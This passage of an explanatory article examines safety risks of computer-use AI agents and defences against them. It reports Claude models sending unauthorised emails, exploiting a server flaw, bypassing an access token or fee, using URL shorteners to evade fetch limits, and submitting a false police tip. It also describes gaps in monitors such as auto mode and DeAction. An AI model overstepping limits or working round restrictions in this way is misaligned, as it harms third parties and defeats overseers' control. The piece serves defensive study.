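The file boundary doesn't depend on where the data would go. But some developers want an agent to manage their cloud services, and it needs a credential to do that. A temporary one with few rights, like the session token in Cowork, would at least be less useful to a thief.

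These limits give less protection when the agent operates a screen. Suppose the pasted prompt told the agent to open the company's cloud console in a logged-in browser, create a new access key and type it into a web form. The file boundary wouldn't protect the key, because the key was never in a file. The network rule would help only if it blocked the site with the form.

### Users who mean harm

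The employee in the exercise was a victim, but some users intend to do damage. *OS-Harm*, a benchmark that Kuntz and colleagues built on OSWorld in 2025, puts deliberate misuse, prompt injection and the model's own misbehaviour into separate categories. This is useful because a defence against one may not work against another. For example, training a model to follow only its user's instructions makes it harder to hijack but doesn't stop a criminal from using it.

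Anthropic published newer evidence on misuse in a February 2026 risk report. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more vulnerable to harmful misuse in some computer-use settings, and in some cases they knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons.

A virtual machine would have made little difference there, because it protects the user's computer from the agent, but the user still receives the agent's work, as intended. A company can still restrict what its employees' agents can reach. For someone using an agent on their own machine, the main defences are the model's training to refuse and the provider's monitoring.

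### Unintended actions on real websites

An agent sometimes goes wrong even when the user is honest and the web page is harmless. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, in *Computer-Use Agents Exhibit Blind Goal-Directedness*, describe a bias towards pursuing a goal whether or not it is safe, feasible or sensible in context. Their benchmark has 90 tasks, some with ambiguous instructions and some with contradictory goals. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, Opus 4.6 occasionally sent unauthorised emails to complete a task. This is the same kind of damage as in the inbox attack, but no planted email caused it.

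Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes cases that affected other people's systems. They fall into four groups:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should have stopped.
- It got around an access token or a fee to reach restricted data.
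- It used URL shorteners, which give a web address a short alias, to get around limits in the tool it used to fetch pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The URL shorteners matter for isolation too, because a shortened address can hide where a request will end up from a rule that inspects only the address the model supplies. People who write such rules have to expect the agent to look for gaps, even when no attacker has told it to.

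Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. On July 18, one of those pages was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the form to say it might have information about a killing. The false tip was marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators.

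Claude had arguably followed its instructions. The test's designers had sent an agent to live pages chosen at random, and some of those were bound to contain forms whose submissions real people read. A monitor that compared the submission with the assigned task might have found nothing wrong.

### Eighty-one days

The police first heard of the tip on October 7, when Anthropic told them. Detection and notification together had taken 81 days.

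Records of what an agent did are of little use until someone searches them for the right thing, which helps explain the delay. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that most of the cases came from a transcript review that began in July. The review started with cybersecurity tests in which internet access was supposed to be off, and later widened to all runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic looked first for severe incidents and only then for milder ones like the tip.

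Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. It did so even though it has more control over Claude than any customer does. As a result, it can't run tests that deliberately use the live web to grade Claude on real tasks.

The new tools blocked every case in the report, according to Rijo. That is encouraging, but known cases are easier to catch than new ones, as they were when OpenAI retrained Atlas against the resignation email. Such tools can also be narrow. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an earlier classifier, in place by the end of August, that detects when a model aggressively probes a test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.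 Filling in a web form during a test that permits internet access doesn't fit any of those three descriptions.

The same August account is fairly good news for isolation. Anthropic searched transcripts of recent tests on unreleased models and found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find sandboxes that staff had misconfigured, and models had used the mistakes, though without compromising anything outside.

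The October report doesn't show how common unintended actions are, because Anthropic didn't publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. Tests may also make models look worse than they are in ordinary use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models and found that all of them did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations. The gap was associated with what a model thought the evaluation was testing. This result may not apply to Claude, and the police received the false tip regardless of what Claude believed about the exercise.

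### One overeager action in six

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode, which approves or blocks actions so that the user sees fewer prompts, catches about 83% of overeager actions before they run, so about one in six gets through. In the browser tests described earlier, almost no injections succeeded with auto mode on. The two results come from different products and tests, so they can't be compared directly, but overeager actions may well be harder to spot because there is no planted text to detect.

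Misses are more serious when a blocked agent can try another route. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of five would succeed 61% of the time. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, but each one still gives the agent another chance, so ending the task after a block, as Anthropic's August classifier does, is safer than just refusing the action. More capable models may also be harder to monitor, since they can find routes that nobody thought to watch.

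### Detecting actions that leave the task

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents DeAction, a detector for both hijacked and mistaken agents. DeAction treats an action as misaligned if the action follows someone else's instructions, causes harm the user didn't want or has no reasonable connection with the task. A clumsy step or a failed attempt at the task doesn't count.

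DeAction checks each action before the agent carries it out. A quick first check approves obvious steps, such as opening the mail program when the task is to send an email. For anything else, a model examines the screenshot for planted instructions, works out what the click would do, predicts the consequences and compares them with the user's request. If DeAction rejects the action, it sends the agent the reason and the agent tries again, up to three times.

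The benchmark, MisActBench, has 2,264 actions from 558 recorded tasks, and human annotators judged 1,000 of the actions to be misaligned. The recordings of hijacked agents come from four existing benchmarks, including OS-Harm. Harmful mistakes are rare in normal runs, so the researchers created more. In one example, the agent extracts the subtitles from a video as the user asked, and the researchers then insert a command that deletes the original video, as if the agent were tidying up.

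| Type of misaligned action | Number in the benchmark | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Follows malicious instructions on the screen | 562 | 89.9% |
| Causes harm by mistake | 210 | 73.8% |
| Irrelevant to the task but harmless | 228 | 67.7% |

DeAction missed about one in ten hijacked actions but more than a quarter of the harmful mistakes. These shares are rough, because together they imply an overall detection rate of 81%, which matches none of the totals Ning and colleagues report for the four models they tried. The pattern is still plausible, since malicious instructions leave visible evidence on the screen and bad decisions often don't.

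The best version, running on GPT-5.1 Thinking, detected 76.8% of misaligned actions, and 89.9% of its alarms were correct. Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 82.8, compared with 66.9 for the better of two earlier methods.

Almost half the actions in the benchmark are misaligned, which raises the share of alarms that are correct. The published figures imply that DeAction wrongly flagged about 7% of the aligned actions. If only one action in a hundred were misaligned, which might be closer to everyday use, about nine in ten alarms would be false.

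False alarms do less damage with DeAction than with a system that only blocks actions, because the agent gets another try. On ordinary OSWorld tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 40.7% of the time with DeAction and 42.9% without it, while the other two agents tested did slightly better with it. The checks took 7.2 seconds of an average 28.1-second step.

DeAction also reduced successful live attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 30 to 3, and on OpenAI's computer-use agent from 21 to 2. The test used 50 tasks with planted instructions, chosen because they had fooled many agents before. But the attacks came from an existing collection, and nobody had revised them to deceive DeAction, which reads the attacker's text on the screen.

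The live tests measured only attacks and completed tasks, not harmful mistakes in ordinary work, so the evidence that DeAction catches such mistakes comes from recordings, many of them with an inserted error. DeAction also relies on the user's instruction to determine what the user wants. In the phishing exercise, that instruction included the theft, and the false police tip came from a task that invited the agent to act on any page it was given.

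An isolated environment can block an action whether or not the user wanted it. If the user had shared the video's folder through Cowork's no-delete mode, the command to remove the original would have failed, whether it was a mistake or sensible tidying. Users who wanted the file gone would have to delete it themselves.
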